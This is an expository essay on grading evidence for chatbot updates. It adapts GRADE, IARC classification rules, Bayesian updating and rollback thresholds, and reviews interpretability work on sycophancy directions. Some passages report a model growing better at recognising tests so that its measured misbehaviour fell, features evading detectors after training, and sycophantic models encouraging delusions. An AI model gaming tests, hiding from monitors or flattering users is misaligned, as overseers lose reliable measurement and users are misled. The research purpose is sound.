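If activity along a direction rises whenever a model flatters someone, the direction might cause the flattery or merely accompany it. *Many Are My Names* (2026) distinguishes activation statistics, which find correlates, from steering, which shows causes. A steering experiment compares replies to the same prompt with and without steering, so it protects against confounding as well as a same-prompt comparison of two model versions does.

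The Russo–Williamson thesis asks for evidence that a cause makes a difference to its effect, as well as evidence of the mechanism connecting them. Steering experiments provide some of both, because they show that changing one part of the network changes the behavior. Parkkinen, Wallmann and colleagues, in *Evaluating Evidence of Mechanisms in Medicine* (2018), accept this overlap and count experiments that manipulate part of a mechanism as mechanistic studies. A panel should avoid counting one steering experiment twice, once as each kind of evidence.

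Another limitation of steering is that it shows the effect of altering activations directly, whereas a panel usually wants to know the effect of an update, which alters the model through training and may change behavior in a different way. A developer could test whether the update works through the same direction. Suppose an update removes 40 sycophantic replies per 1,000 and weakens activity along a sycophancy direction. If the developer restores that activity to its old level in the new version and 30 of the 40 sycophantic replies return, this would suggest that the weakened activity accounts for about three-quarters of the update's effect. The result would not be conclusive, because the restored activity might produce sycophancy in a way that it never did in the old version.

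### Why a feature may explain less than it seems to

Several quite different interventions change how sycophantic a model is. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (Kelkar, Kakaria et al., 2026) compared a vector built from sycophantic and honest answers with vectors for the roles of skeptic, judge and devil's advocate, which other researchers had made for general use. On a test of philosophical opinions, the role vectors had on average 68% of the purpose-built vector's effect in Gemma 2 27B and 98% in Qwen 3 32B, even though the two kinds of vector pointed in almost unrelated directions. Sofroniew and colleagues found that emotion vectors affect sycophancy too. So none of these directions can be the whole mechanism, and a model could stay sycophantic after a developer suppressed one of them.

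In Kelkar and colleagues' experiment on Qwen, pushing the activations in ten random directions also reduced sycophancy, by roughly a third to a half as much as the role vectors did. Part of the role vectors' effect may therefore come from disturbing the model. Random directions did much less on Gemma. In *GDM Mech Interp Progress Updates*, Nanda, Conmy and colleagues reported negative results on practical tasks for sparse autoencoders, a more elaborate method that splits a model's activations into many separate features. Google DeepMind's team then gave the method a lower priority.

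The label on a direction may be too narrow or wrong. The datasets that most strongly activated Yang and colleagues' direction often featured named characters and words such as "pleased", "glad" and "fun", so the direction may partly represent cheerfulness. AI graders can make a similar mistake. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), a steered model was asked how an employee would answer a manager whose new process clearly isn't an improvement. It replied with a confused passage about the employee's happy, smiling clients, which an AI grader scored 79.2 for sycophancy.

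Other directions stop predicting behavior when researchers test them on new data. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) looked for a direction in each model's activity that would predict whether it was about to abandon a correct answer under pressure. They scored the predictions on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In a first sample from Qwen2.5-1.5B, the direction scored 0.81 on the examples they had used to find it, but only 0.53 on questions they had held back. With more data, the best score on held-back questions was 0.58, and in Llama-3.2-1B it was 0.55. The same method perfectly detected whether the user had objected at all, so it could find a strong direction when one existed. Larger models, or other parts of these two, might still have a usable direction for giving in.

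Findings often fail to carry over to other models and tasks. Kelkar and colleagues reduced sycophancy in Gemma by steering toward either a scientist or a contrarian role, but reduced it in Qwen by steering away from those roles. *No Matter Who You Are* (2026) studied features related to how a text addresses someone. Steering with these features changed sycophancy in chatbots but often failed to do so in models that had only been pre-trained. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work showing that the effects of steering also vary with the trait, the wording of the prompt and the layer. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) warns that monitoring with a vector also becomes unreliable on data unlike the examples that produced it.

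Nobody can identify every relevant step in a large language model, as Howick's standard requires. Two leading teams have stopped treating complete understanding as their main goal. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced that it was moving from ambitious reverse-engineering to practical problems. A year later, Lindsey described a similar change at Anthropic, whose team now focuses on detecting misbehavior that a model does not reveal in words and finding the causes of unwanted behavior.

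### Rating one finding in three steps

Parkkinen and colleagues propose that reviewers rate mechanistic evidence by examining the methods, then how well the researchers carried them out, and finally how stable the results are. Reviewers give the claim being assessed one of seven ratings. The four highest are "established", "provisionally established", "arguable" and "speculative", and the other three are for claims that the evidence counts against.

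*SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) is a good candidate for this procedure. It tested whether a direction in Qwen3-14B is specific to sycophancy. The researchers built the direction from pairs of contrasting answers and measured how far it shifted the model toward the non-sycophantic answer on 128 questions. The average shift was 4.23 on a logarithmic scale. They then compared this shift with those produced by 960 other directions, each adjusted to disturb the model's predictions on neutral prompts by the same amount.

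| Comparison directions (320 of each) | Shift that 5% of them exceeded | Number that beat 4.23 |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.35 | 0 |
| Random, within the main patterns of the model's activations | 3.84 | 0 |
| Rebuilt from the same pairs after randomly swapping their labels | 4.12 | 4 |

Reviewers would first ask whether the methods are well understood, whether the system studied resembles the one they care about, and whether any surrogate outcome is appropriate. Steering is a common method, and Luo and colleagues' comparisons address its main known weakness, that any disturbance might have an effect. The model studied is itself a chatbot, so it is closer to the system of interest than a rat is to a human in a cancer study, though a panel may be interested in a different chatbot. The evidence is weakest on the outcome, because a shift in preference between two prepared answers is a poor surrogate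 for what the model writes.

The researchers ran the study unusually well. They fixed their criteria in advance and kept every failed run. They also checked that a direction could pass their tests, and found that one for continuing English text in French passed in two models. However, their AI grader proved unreliable when they checked it against human ratings.

The results are less stable. The sycophancy direction clearly outperformed both kinds of random direction, but against directions computed from randomly swapped labels it narrowly missed the researchers' strict threshold (P = 0.016, with a limit of 0.01). This miss is weaker evidence against the direction than it seems, because random swaps often leave much of the original direction in place, and all four directions that outperformed it were very similar to it. A more serious problem is that steering pushed the model the wrong way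 on at least seven of the 128 questions. On independent data, steering still shifted the model's preferences but did not reliably increase the number of correct answers. Three people who rated the model's written answers found no clear improvement in how it corrected factual errors.

For example, a panel could rate the claim that this direction represents sycophancy in Qwen3-14B as "arguable". A higher rating of "provisionally established" seems fair for the narrower claim that steering with the direction shifts the model's preference between prepared answers. If the first claim were made about a different company's chatbot based on the same study, it would be speculative at best.

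### How IARC lets mechanisms change a classification

The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) classifies substances and other exposures by how strong the evidence is that they cause cancer. Under the rules in its preamble (IARC, 2019), experts separately rate studies of cancer in people, studies of cancer in animals, and mechanistic evidence, then combine the three ratings.

The experts grade mechanistic evidence as strong, limited or inadequate. They search for it systematically using a list of ten characteristics that known human carcinogens often share, such as damaging genes or suppressing the immune system. IARC's *Key Characteristics of Carcinogens* (2025) reports that they had applied the list to about 100 agents.

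The effect is clearest when the other evidence stays the same. Suppose there is sufficient evidence that a chemical causes cancer in animals but inadequate evidence from studies of cancer in people:

| Mechanistic evidence | Classification |
|---|---|
| Strong, from people exposed to the chemical | Carcinogenic to humans |
| Strong, from human cells or tissues | Probably carcinogenic |
| Strong only in experimental systems, or limited or inadequate | Possibly carcinogenic |
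| Strong evidence that the mechanism in animals does not operate in humans | Not classifiable |

Mechanistic evidence can therefore move the chemical up two categories or down one. The rules give the most weight to evidence from exposed people. A similar rule for chatbots would give the most weight to tests of features in the deployed model on real conversations, less to tests of the same model on artificial prompts, and the least to findings in a small open model such as SmolLM3.

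IARC also warns that a characteristic may be common among harmless substances. One example is oxidative stress, a kind of chemical damage to cells, which the experts interpret cautiously unless other characteristics accompany it. The American Chemistry Council, a chemical industry group with an interest in the outcome, objects that other characteristics need similar caution and that IARC should not raise a classification because of such laboratory results. The same worry applies to language models. As Fel and colleagues point out, a model has to recognize a harmful request to refuse it, so activity in a "harm" feature could mean that the model is working properly.

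### What a panel could do with internal evidence

Developers have less reason than IARC to let mechanistic evidence raise a rating. Nobody can deliberately expose people to a suspected carcinogen, and for many substances there are no studies of cancer in people. But a developer can test whether an update reduced sycophantic replies by running the old and new versions on thousands of prompts. Researchers also have no list of internal features repeatedly found in harmful models and rarely in harmless ones. For now, a panel should keep mechanistic evidence in a separate stream and not let it raise a rating.

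Internal evidence can be more useful for judging indirectness, especially when a model may recognize that it is being tested. The rate of misaligned behavior on Anthropic's standard tests fell to zero with Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* explains that the model had become much better at noticing the tests. Lindsey's team therefore steered it against this awareness during the pre-release audit. If misbehavior returns under such steering, a panel has a specific reason to rate down the original result. If it doesn't, the panel should be only somewhat reassured, because the steering may have suppressed only part of the model's awareness.

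Internal evidence can also help a developer decide which side effects to test for. Sofroniew and colleagues linked happy, loving and calm vectors to sycophancy, and found that suppressing them made the model harsher. A developer that finds its update has weakened these features should test for needless harshness, even if no user has complained. The results of that test would then be the evidence for the rating.

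The same approach suits tools that describe a model's activations in words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained one copy of a model to describe the model's activations and another to reconstruct them from the description. A description can be good enough for reconstruction and still contain false statements, since the training does not explicitly reward truth. When the researchers used this tool in the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, they checked its suggestions using other methods, including changes to the prompts.

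A developer that uses an internal feature in training needs a new way to measure it afterward. Fel and colleagues trained models to rely less on a sycophancy direction when choosing between replies, which reduced sycophancy without changing the preference data. But training against a feature can move it to a different direction, where the original detector may miss it. In most of their settings, the researchers could find the feature again by fitting a new detector to the trained model. A panel should therefore treat a good reading from the old detector much like a good score on test questions the model saw in training.

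## Whether evidence grades are meaningful and repeatable

A panel has to rate the evidence for each outcome as high, moderate, low or very low. These ratings are useful only if they mean something definite and another panel with the same evidence would choose the same ratings. Philosophers have questioned what the ratings mean, and medical researchers have tested how well raters agree and whether higher ratings go with more reliable results.

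### Stegenga's arguments against evidence hierarchies

In *Down with the Hierarchies* (2013), the philosopher Jacob Stegenga argues that medicine should stop ranking kinds of evidence altogether. He mainly objects to the view that a higher-level study is always more reliable than a lower-level one, other things being equal. One textbook even told doctors to stop reading any study that wasn't randomized.

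People who argue for randomization usually describe an ideal trial, but doctors have to rely on real ones. Smaller trials had suggested that the diabetes drug rosiglitazone caused heart disease and death, so its manufacturer, GlaxoSmithKline, ran a trial called RECORD. The company counted hospital stays and deaths from any cardiovascular cause, which probably included many that had nothing to do with the drug. The participants were also unusually healthy, and had heart attacks at about 40% of the rate of comparable people outside the trial.

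A developer could hide a harm in the same way by counting all complaints together. Suppose an update doubles complaints about dangerous advice from 2 to 4 per 10,000 users, while other complaints stay at 40. Total complaints rise from 42 to 44 per 10,000, an increase of about 5%.

Poor trials are also common. Stegenga cites a review of 107 trials of one treatment, in which 85% left it unclear whether researchers had concealed which group the next patient would join. These examples are a good reason not to trust a study just because it is randomized, but they are a weaker objection to GRADE, because reviewers using GRADE are supposed to look for such flaws. For example, they could rate RECORD down for indirectness because of both its outcome and its participants.

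Stegenga also argues that different claims need different hierarchies. Researchers usually design trials to detect benefits, and doctors discover most serious harms only after a drug is on sale. Jerkert (2021), in *On the Meaning of Medical Evidence Hierarchies*, thinks it matters more whether researchers specified the outcome in advance. A trial that counts survivors also counts deaths, so it is equally good evidence about both. Likewise, an A/B test can detect a harm the developer chose to measure, but the developer may need complaints and monitoring to learn of unforeseen harms.

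GRADE is more vulnerable to the objection that hierarchies cannot combine different kinds of evidence. Under Core GRADE, reviewers consider non-randomized studies when there are no trials or the trials provide only low or very low certainty. If an A/B test, monitoring data and expert testers all support the same conclusion, a panel should be more confident in it, but GRADE has no rule for how much more.

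In a formal argument, Stegenga compares GRADE with checklists that score each study, some on as many as 35 features. Two studies that score 81 and 64 can be ranked, but their scores can't be recovered from the ranking. A checklist score can also weight each flaw appropriately, whereas a GRADE reviewer normally lowers the rating by one or two levels. Randomized evidence with a single fatal flaw may therefore be rated low when it deserves very low.

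This is correct, but a score contains more information only if its numbers are meaningful. A study could earn 23 of 24 points and still be useless because it lost the last point for measuring the wrong outcome. Stegenga warns against overestimating the rigor of these scores, much as Lewin and colleagues do for qualitative evidence.

Stegenga argues that GRADE has in effect abandoned the hierarchy, since it lets other features of a study override the study's design. If so, most of the case against hierarchies no longer applies to GRADE. But study design still determines where each rating starts, and that choice of starting point needs a justification.

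### What it means to rank one kind of evidence above another

According to Jerkert, people who argue about evidence hierarchies rarely say what the order means. The table applies the four main possible meanings to A/B tests and to monitoring before and after a release.

| Reading | What it would mean for a developer |
|---|---|
| Non-overlapping | Even the worst A/B test is stronger evidence than the best monitoring data |
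| Other things equal | An A/B test is stronger than monitoring data that match it in every other respect |
| Typically stronger | An ordinary A/B test is stronger than ordinary monitoring data |
| Ideally stronger | The best feasible A/B test is stronger than the best feasible monitoring data |

The non-overlapping reading, that every trial ranks above every observational study, doesn't fit GRADE, because reviewers can rate a bad trial below a good observational study. Jerkert rejects the second reading, that trials rank higher other things equal, because real trials and observational studies differ in too many ways, such as who takes part, for anyone to say what "other things equal" would mean.

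The last two readings can lead to opposite answers. Suppose five A/B tests have strengths of 3, 6, 7, 8 and 9 on a scale of 0 to 10, and five sets of monitoring data have strengths of 2, 3, 4, 5 and 10. The A/B tests are typically stronger, with a median of 7 against 4, but the strongest piece of evidence is a set of monitoring data.

Jerkert thinks "typically stronger" fits GRADE best, although its developers have never said so. If the starting levels described ideal studies, reviewers should only be able to lower them, but GRADE also lets reviewers raise them.

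On this reading, a starting level is a testable claim about how good studies of a certain kind usually are. Medical researchers can at least compare the results of trials and observational studies of the same treatments. The starting levels proposed earlier for AI evidence rest mainly on reasoning about confounding, because nobody has checked how often ordinary A/B tests of chatbots are right.

### Blunt on what GRADE leaves out

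*Hierarchies of Evidence in Evidence-Based Medicine*, a doctoral thesis by Blunt (2015), argues that most earlier criticism applies only to some hierarchies, and only on some interpretations of them. Conditional hierarchies such as GRADE, in which a rating depends on more than the study's design, withstand this criticism. It is still relevant because many people use simpler hierarchies. In a later blog post, *Are hierarchies history?*, Blunt looked at Google searches related to hierarchies of evidence and found many for older lists and pyramids, but GRADE was "nowhere to be seen".

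Blunt adds a new objection, which is that GRADE concentrates on the average effect of a treatment. It leaves out how much the effect varies between patients and why, although this information can improve their care. Consider two invented updates, both meant to stop a chatbot from endorsing bad plans:

| Update | Effect on 90% of users | Effect on the other 10% | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
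| A | 20 fewer endorsements per 1,000 replies | 20 fewer | 20 fewer |
| B | 30 fewer endorsements per 1,000 replies | 70 more | 20 fewer |

A panel could give both updates the same rating for the same average effect, even if the remaining 10% are users in distress. Core GRADE's rules on subgroups partly address this objection, but reviewers may still miss a difference that nobody predicted. A developer should therefore always include users in distress as a subgroup and report how much the effect varied across other kinds of conversation, even if it cannot yet explain why.

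### Two "low" ratings with different remedies

A four-level scale also hides why the evidence is weak. In this invented example, two developers each want to know whether an update reduces harmful replies in ordinary use:

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | 2,000 realistic prompts per version | 100,000 multiple-choice questions per version |
| Result | Failures fall from 0.5% to 0.3% | Failures fall from 12% to 6% |
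| Reason for rating down | Imprecision, two levels | Indirectness, two levels |
| Rating | Low | Low |
| Next step | Run more of the same prompts | Write realistic prompts |

If Developer B's managers see only the word "low", they may pay for another 100,000 multiple-choice questions and learn almost nothing.

GRADE's defenders accept that its four levels are somewhat arbitrary. *Methods for the Development of Healthcare Practice Recommendations* describes quality of evidence as a continuum, but says the "advantages of simplicity, transparency, and vividness" outweigh what is lost by dividing it into levels. Defenders can also reply that reviewers are supposed to state their reasons for each rating, so the two developers would know what to do next.

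The reply works only if reviewers state their reasons in enough detail. *Efficacy and Evidence Certainty of High‐Frequency rTMS for Cognitive Impairment*, a review of magnetic brain stimulation, rated the evidence for 54 outcomes and listed the reasons for rating each one down. It gave the same two reasons, "imprecision" and "suspected risk of bias", for rating the evidence for one result very low and for another low. The first result had a much wider confidence interval, so the reviewers may have taken off two levels for imprecision instead of one, but the listed reasons do not show whether they did. A developer's table should record how many levels each concern lowered the rating and the numbers behind that judgment.

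### Would another panel give the same grade?

Raters agree more when they use GRADE than when they rely on intuition. In *The GRADE approach is reproducible in assessing the quality of evidence* (Mustafa, Santesso and colleagues, 2013), ten students of research methods and 15 members of the GRADE working group rated the evidence for 16 outcomes, first by overall impression and then with GRADE. Reliability for two raters, on a scale where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.31 to 0.66 among the students and from 0.27 to 0.72 among the members. Guyatt and several other developers of GRADE co-wrote the paper, so they had an interest in the result.

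Adding raters helped further. Reliability was between 0.74 and 0.80 with three raters, and between 0.79 and 0.84 with four. These figures rise almost exactly as a standard formula predicts for the average of several independent ratings:

reliability of the average = *k* × *r* ÷ [1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*]

Here *k* is the number of raters and *r* is the reliability of a single rater. If the published figures describe averages, that reliability was only about 0.5. Letting two raters discuss the evidence and agree on a rating did not improve reliability. A developer would therefore do better to collect three or four independent ratings before anyone discusses them.

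Hartling, Fernandes and colleagues (2012) found less agreement in *From the Trenches*, when they had pairs of experienced reviewers apply GRADE to three medical reviews. They measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 if raters agree no more than they would by chance and 1 if they always agree.

| Judgment | Bronchiolitis | Torn shoulder tendons | Pain after hip fracture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of bias | 0.41 | Agreed in 33% of cases | 0.06 |
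| Inconsistency | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.79 |
| Imprecision | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| Overall rating | 0.44 | Agreed in 58% of cases | 0.18 |

The table gives percentages instead of kappa where one reviewer always chose the same answer, because kappa can't be calculated in those cases. Agreement about imprecision was poor partly because reviewers often had no accepted threshold for an important effect. Hartling and colleagues concluded that reviewers must set this threshold in advance, which Core GRADE now emphasizes. The reviewers also disagreed about what "very low" meant, since some thought it applied only when there was no evidence.

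Some disagreement begins before anyone assigns a grade. Guyatt and colleagues report that raters often disagree when they use RoB 2, a popular tool for judging a trial's risk of bias. Review teams also combine those judgments differently. One team considered a study at high risk if it had a single serious problem, another required two problems and a third required three. Guyatt and colleagues consider a threshold of one or two reasonable and anything higher questionable, but acknowledge that nobody knows how often a risk of bias leads to actual bias.

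A developer's panels will probably disagree more than most medical reviewers do. *Interrater reliability of grading strength of evidence* (Berkman, Lohr and colleagues, 2013) found that experienced reviewers could reach very different conclusions from the same evidence. Agreement was worst when the evidence mixed trials with observational studies, measured an outcome in several ways or seemed to show no difference. Evidence about a chatbot update often has all three features.

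Panels may disagree especially often about indirectness. It is the GRADE concern that requires the most judgment, according to *Automating Quality Assessment of Medical Evidence in Systematic Reviews*, and it is also the main weakness of most evidence about AI models. A company could reduce disagreement by writing rules, such as how many levels to lower the grade when the evidence is thumbs-up ratings. Even if the rules were wrong, every panel would apply them in the same way, and the company could correct them later.

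### Do higher grades predict more stable results?

Raters could agree perfectly and still be wrong. If grades are accurate, estimates with high grades should change less than those with lower grades when new studies come out.

Gartlehner, Dobrescu and colleagues (2015), in *Assessing the Predictive Validity of Strength of Evidence Grades*, tested whether grades predict if early estimates will remain stable, using 50 bodies of evidence that Cochrane reviewers had rated high. They used the earlier trials in each one, such as the first four or the first six, to prepare 160 files showing what reviewers would have known at the time. Thirteen reviewers who did not know the final results graded the files under a US government version of GRADE, with two reviewers per file. An early estimate counted as stable if the final estimate was similar in size and its statistical significance had not changed.

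In an earlier survey, producers and users of reviews expected at least 86% of high-rated estimates to remain stable. Only 71% to 76% did, depending on how strictly the researchers defined a similar size. Respondents expected no more than 33% of the lowest-rated estimates to remain stable, but 54% did even under the strictest definition.

The researchers also calculated a C index, which is the probability that a randomly chosen stable estimate has a higher grade than a randomly chosen unstable one, with ties counting as half. Chance would give 0.5 and perfect grades would give 1. The grades scored between 0.56 and 0.58.

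This is a poor result, but the study may make GRADE look worse than it is. Only 17 files received a high rating, so 71% means 12 of 17, and the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 90%. Gartlehner and colleagues also chose only questions on which the evidence eventually became strong, so the weak early evidence in their sample may have been more accurate than weak evidence usually is.

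Djulbegovic, Ahmed and colleagues (2022), in *High quality (certainty) evidence changes less often than low‐quality evidence*, avoided that selection by comparing 207 Cochrane reviews with their later updates. Evidence first rated low or very low had about twice the odds of a rating change as evidence first rated moderate or high. But when ratings changed, in either direction, the estimated effects did not systematically grow or shrink.

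The lack of a systematic difference doesn't show that weak evidence is as accurate as strong evidence. If half of the weak estimates are much too high and the other half much too low, their average can be right even though every estimate is far off. The comparison was also imprecise because only 16 reviews with usable estimates moved down from moderate or high.

A related study of updated Cochrane reviews suggests that the highest rating is the most informative. Djulbegovic, Koletsi and colleagues conclude in *High certainty evidence is stable and trustworthy* that evidence rated moderate may be as likely to change as evidence rated lower. A developer should therefore not treat moderate certainty as nearly as good as high, and should pay more attention to the reasons for a rating than to whether it is moderate or low.

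### Bayesian updating as an alternative

Bayesian updating combines different kinds of evidence into one probability, which GRADE cannot do. It starts with the probability that a claim is true and adjusts it for each new piece of evidence:

new odds = old odds × (chance of this evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance of this evidence if it is false)

In the earlier example, the developer with the uneasy specialist had evidence with an illustrative rating of low at best. Suppose that 60% of the company's past updates helped users, making the starting odds 1.5 to 1, and that the other figures below are also known.

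| Evidence | Chance if the update helps | Chance if it doesn't | Probability that it helps, after this evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | | 60% |
| Offline scores improve | 90% | 45% | 75% |
| Live users rate the replies higher | 40% | 60% | 67% |
| The specialist is uneasy | 10% | 40% | 33% |

In this example, the higher user ratings lower the probability because users often rate an update higher when it flatters them. The final figure of 33% is more informative than a grade of "low", which would not show that the evidence as a whole points against the update.

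But the calculation requires seven numbers that the company probably doesn't have. If specialists were uneasy about 30% of helpful updates instead of 10%, the final probability would be 60%, the same as the starting probability. The calculation also assumes that the three results are independent once we know whether the update helps. If the offline grader and the live users both reward flattering phrases, multiplying their results counts the effect of those phrases twice.

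A panel can assign a grade without estimating any of these probabilities, so GRADE is more practical for a company with few records. A company that kept records of its past updates could use them to estimate the probabilities and test its grades.

### Testing a grading scheme on past updates

A developer could copy the design of Gartlehner and colleagues. An employee who will not grade anything would prepare a file on each past update, containing only what the company knew on the day of release, with names and dates removed. Three or more people who had not worked on the updates would read the files and write down a first impression before applying the scheme, as the raters did in the study by Mustafa and colleagues. The company could then see whether the scheme improved on intuition.

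The company must decide beforehand what counts as success. It could count an update as successful if, three months later, the effect in live conversations was at least half as large as in the tests and the company had not reversed the update because of a fault. Rollbacks alone would be a poor measure, because a company may reverse a good update when users miss the old personality, or keep a harmful one because nobody noticed the problem.

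Suppose the raters graded 60 updates, with these invented results:

| Grade | Held up | Did not hold up |
|---|---|---|
| High | 6 | 0 |
| Moderate | 18 | 3 |
| Low | 16 | 5 |
| Very low | 8 | 4 |

Pairing each update that held up with each one that didn't gives 48 × 12 = 576 pairs. The successful update has the higher grade in 298 pairs and the same grade in 166, so the C index is (298 + 83) ÷ 576 = 0.66. This would be better than the medical result, but the 95% interval is about 0.50 to 0.82, so 60 updates would barely be enough to show that the grades were better than chance.

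Raters may also recognize a famous failure, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025, and know how it turned out even with its name removed, so the company should leave out such cases or analyze them separately. The sample also excludes updates that the company never released, which probably had the weakest evidence or the worst results. The company could include some of these by running the unreleased versions on recorded conversations and checking whether the original tests correctly predicted their replies, although this would not show how users would have reacted.

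## From a grade to a decision to release, hold or roll back

A developer whose grades had predicted past updates well would still have to decide what to do about the next one. The developer may be very uncertain whether an update harms people and still be right to withdraw it the same day. GRADE allows for this because panels rate the certainty of the evidence separately from the strength of their recommendation.

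### What goes into a recommendation

In *Core GRADE 7* (2025), Guyatt tells panels to make a strong recommendation when the desirable consequences clearly outweigh the undesirable ones, and a conditional one when the balance is less clear. Panels always consider the benefits, harms and burdens, the certainty of the evidence, and the values and preferences of the people affected. They write down which values they assumed. Cost, feasibility, acceptability and equity are secondary for an individual patient but matter more in decisions about a population.

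A chatbot's default manner affects all its users, so a developer also needs to consider secondary factors such as feasibility and equity. Rolling back is feasible only if the old version still works with the current app. An update raises a question of equity if it helps English speakers but not Hindi speakers, or if only paying subscribers get the safer model.

The panel should leave the company's revenue off its list. When users leave because a franker chatbot bores them, this hurts the company but may not hurt the users. Managers can weigh revenue afterward, and if they overrule the panel because of it, the record will include that reason. OpenAI has divided responsibility similarly for severe risks. Under its April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the advice, and a committee of the board oversees them.

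When a recommendation is conditional, doctors discuss the choice with each patient. A developer could similarly offer the new behavior as a setting. This works for matters of taste, such as how chatty the model is, but less well for sycophancy, because the people who most need a franker chatbot may be the least likely to turn the setting on.

### Strong recommendations on weak evidence

Panels normally make strong recommendations only when certainty is high or moderate. A MAGICapp help page for guideline writers, *When to make strong recommendations based upon low or very low confidence*, lists five exceptions. In each, the panel would have little to regret if later evidence proved it wrong. The chatbot examples are illustrative.

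| Situation | Medical example | Chatbot counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| A life is at risk and the treatment may save it | Give oseltamivir for avian flu, based on evidence from seasonal flu | Add a filter that may stop the model from describing suicide methods to users in crisis |
| The benefit is uncertain and the harm is well established | Avoid a drug combination for lung scarring | Hold an update that may make replies warmer but clearly adds false statements |
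| Two options may work equally well, and one is clearly safer or cheaper | Clear a stomach infection instead of using radiotherapy for an early lymphoma | Change the system prompt instead of retraining the model |
| Two options work equally well, and one may be more harmful | Avoid newer anti-clotting drugs in pregnancy | Choose between two equally useful versions by avoiding the one that may give worse medical advice |
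| The treatment may cause catastrophic harm | Avoid testosterone in men with prostate cancer, because it may spread the cancer | Hold or roll back a popular version that may encourage users' delusions |

The life-threatening case has the least convincing counterpart in AI deployment. Patients with avian flu had no effective alternative to oseltamivir, but a developer can often send users in crisis to a different model or point them to a crisis line. The developer should compare the filter with those options before treating the choice as urgent.

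The exception for possible catastrophic harm is the most useful one for rollbacks, because it applies even when the update has real benefits and the evidence of harm is weak. For example, testosterone probably improves quality of life for men who lack it, but the Endocrine Society still recommended against it for those with prostate cancer.

Panels can abuse these exceptions. In *Strong recommendations from low certainty evidence* (2023), Chong, Sharp and colleagues found that 96 of the 151 strong recommendations in eight Irish national guidelines had low or very low certainty evidence, or no studies. Of the 78 that had some evidence, at least 55 fitted one of the five situations, but the panels never said which. *Comprehensive consideration of multiple determinants from evidence to recommendations in guidelines* judged that 91 of 104 strong recommendations on weak evidence were appropriate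 in guidelines that used GRADE, but only 19 of 504 were in guidelines for traditional Chinese medicine.

Panels do this partly because they fear that readers will ignore a conditional recommendation, according to earlier research that Chong and colleagues cite. Safety staff who expect a product team to ignore anything short of "do not release" will be tempted to do the same. A developer should therefore require its panel to name the exception it is using and explain why it applies.

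### The expected loss from each choice

Suppose testers suspect that a new version makes some users' delusions worse, and a proper test will take two weeks. The table gives invented losses, in arbitrary units, for those two weeks. If a sound version is held back, users lose 2 units of benefit. Rolling back a released version adds a further loss of 3 units, whether or not it is sound, because users have to readjust.

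| Choice for the next two weeks | Loss if the version is seriously harmful | Loss if it is sound | Expected loss if the chance of harm is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release it or leave it running | 100 | 0 | 10 |
| Hold it before release | 0 | 2 | 1.8 |
| Roll it back after release | 3 | 5 | 4.8 |

At a 10% chance of harm, the developer should hold the version if it is unreleased and roll it back if it is live, although the version is probably sound. The lowest probability that justifies a rollback is:

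threshold = loss from a needless rollback ÷ (loss from a needless rollback + loss that a justified rollback prevents)

A needless rollback loses 5 units and a justified one prevents a loss of 97, so the threshold for rolling back is a chance of serious harm of 5 ÷ 102, or about 5%. The same calculation gives about 2% for holding an unreleased version. The developer therefore needs enough evidence to put the chance below 2% before it releases a version, but only enough to put it above 5% before it rolls one back. If the chance is 3%, it should hold an unreleased version but leave a live one running.

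OpenAI's 2025 promise to let qualitative signals block a launch makes sense given these figures, because a short delay does little harm. Rolling back a version for a smaller fault would require much stronger evidence. If the version had an irritating habit that did users 6 units of harm, a justified rollback would prevent only 3 of those units, and the threshold would rise to 62.5%.

The panel has to estimate the probability of harm in this calculation separately from the GRADE rating, because low certainty that an update causes harm is different from a low chance that it does. A rough estimate is often enough. In this example, the developer should roll back whether the chance of harm is 10% or 40%.

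### What makes a rollback costly

The threshold for a rollback rises as users grow attached to the new version. If six months of use raised the burden of readjusting from 3 units to 20, the developer would need about a 22% chance of harm to justify a rollback. It therefore has good reason to look hardest for faults in the first days after a release. But some users may miss only the flattery, so the developer should not count all attachment as a benefit.

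A rollback also restores the old version's faults. Suppose the update had corrected poor replies to users in distress, and their return would do 30 units of harm over the two weeks. The threshold would then be about 34%. The developer should look for an alternative to a full rollback, such as sending only the affected conversations to the old model or adding a temporary instruction to the system prompt. The developer can check either one quickly with a same-prompt comparison.

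Harm that has already happened creates other work for the developer, though it does not change which version is better for the next two weeks. Someone who stopped taking a medicine because the chatbot approved will not learn of the mistake when the developer switches versions, so the developer may need to find the affected conversations and contact the users. It should also test how the old version behaves in conversations that began with the faulty one, since a model that reads several flattering replies may continue in the same style.

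A developer cannot withdraw copies of a model that people have downloaded. If the model is harmful, the harm continues for as long as people use it, so the developer needs stronger evidence before releasing a downloadable model than before releasing one that runs only on its own servers.

### How much evidence to demand

In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), Navaie proposes that safety claims should require more evidence the more severe and irreversible the possible failures are. Most AI researchers would be pleased with a model that succeeds 99.9% of the time, but the remaining 0.1% could include a catastrophe. Aircraft designers aim for fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, a developer would need about 3 billion independent conversations without a catastrophic failure to show a similarly low rate per conversation.

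AI researchers lack the accident records and well-defined types of failure that would make that figure meaningful, so Navaie does not propose it as a target. Navaie instead asks researchers to make their claims easy for others to check. In a pilot study, Navaie found no independent check of the central claim in any of ten papers on AI alignment. The sample is small and Navaie was the only coder, but the result suggests that such checks are uncommon.

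Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) warn in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that high standards of evidence for government regulation can also do harm. If officials must have strong evidence of a danger before they act, they will neglect dangers that nobody has studied well. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. Casper and colleagues therefore want governments to begin with rules that help people find and study the risks of AI.

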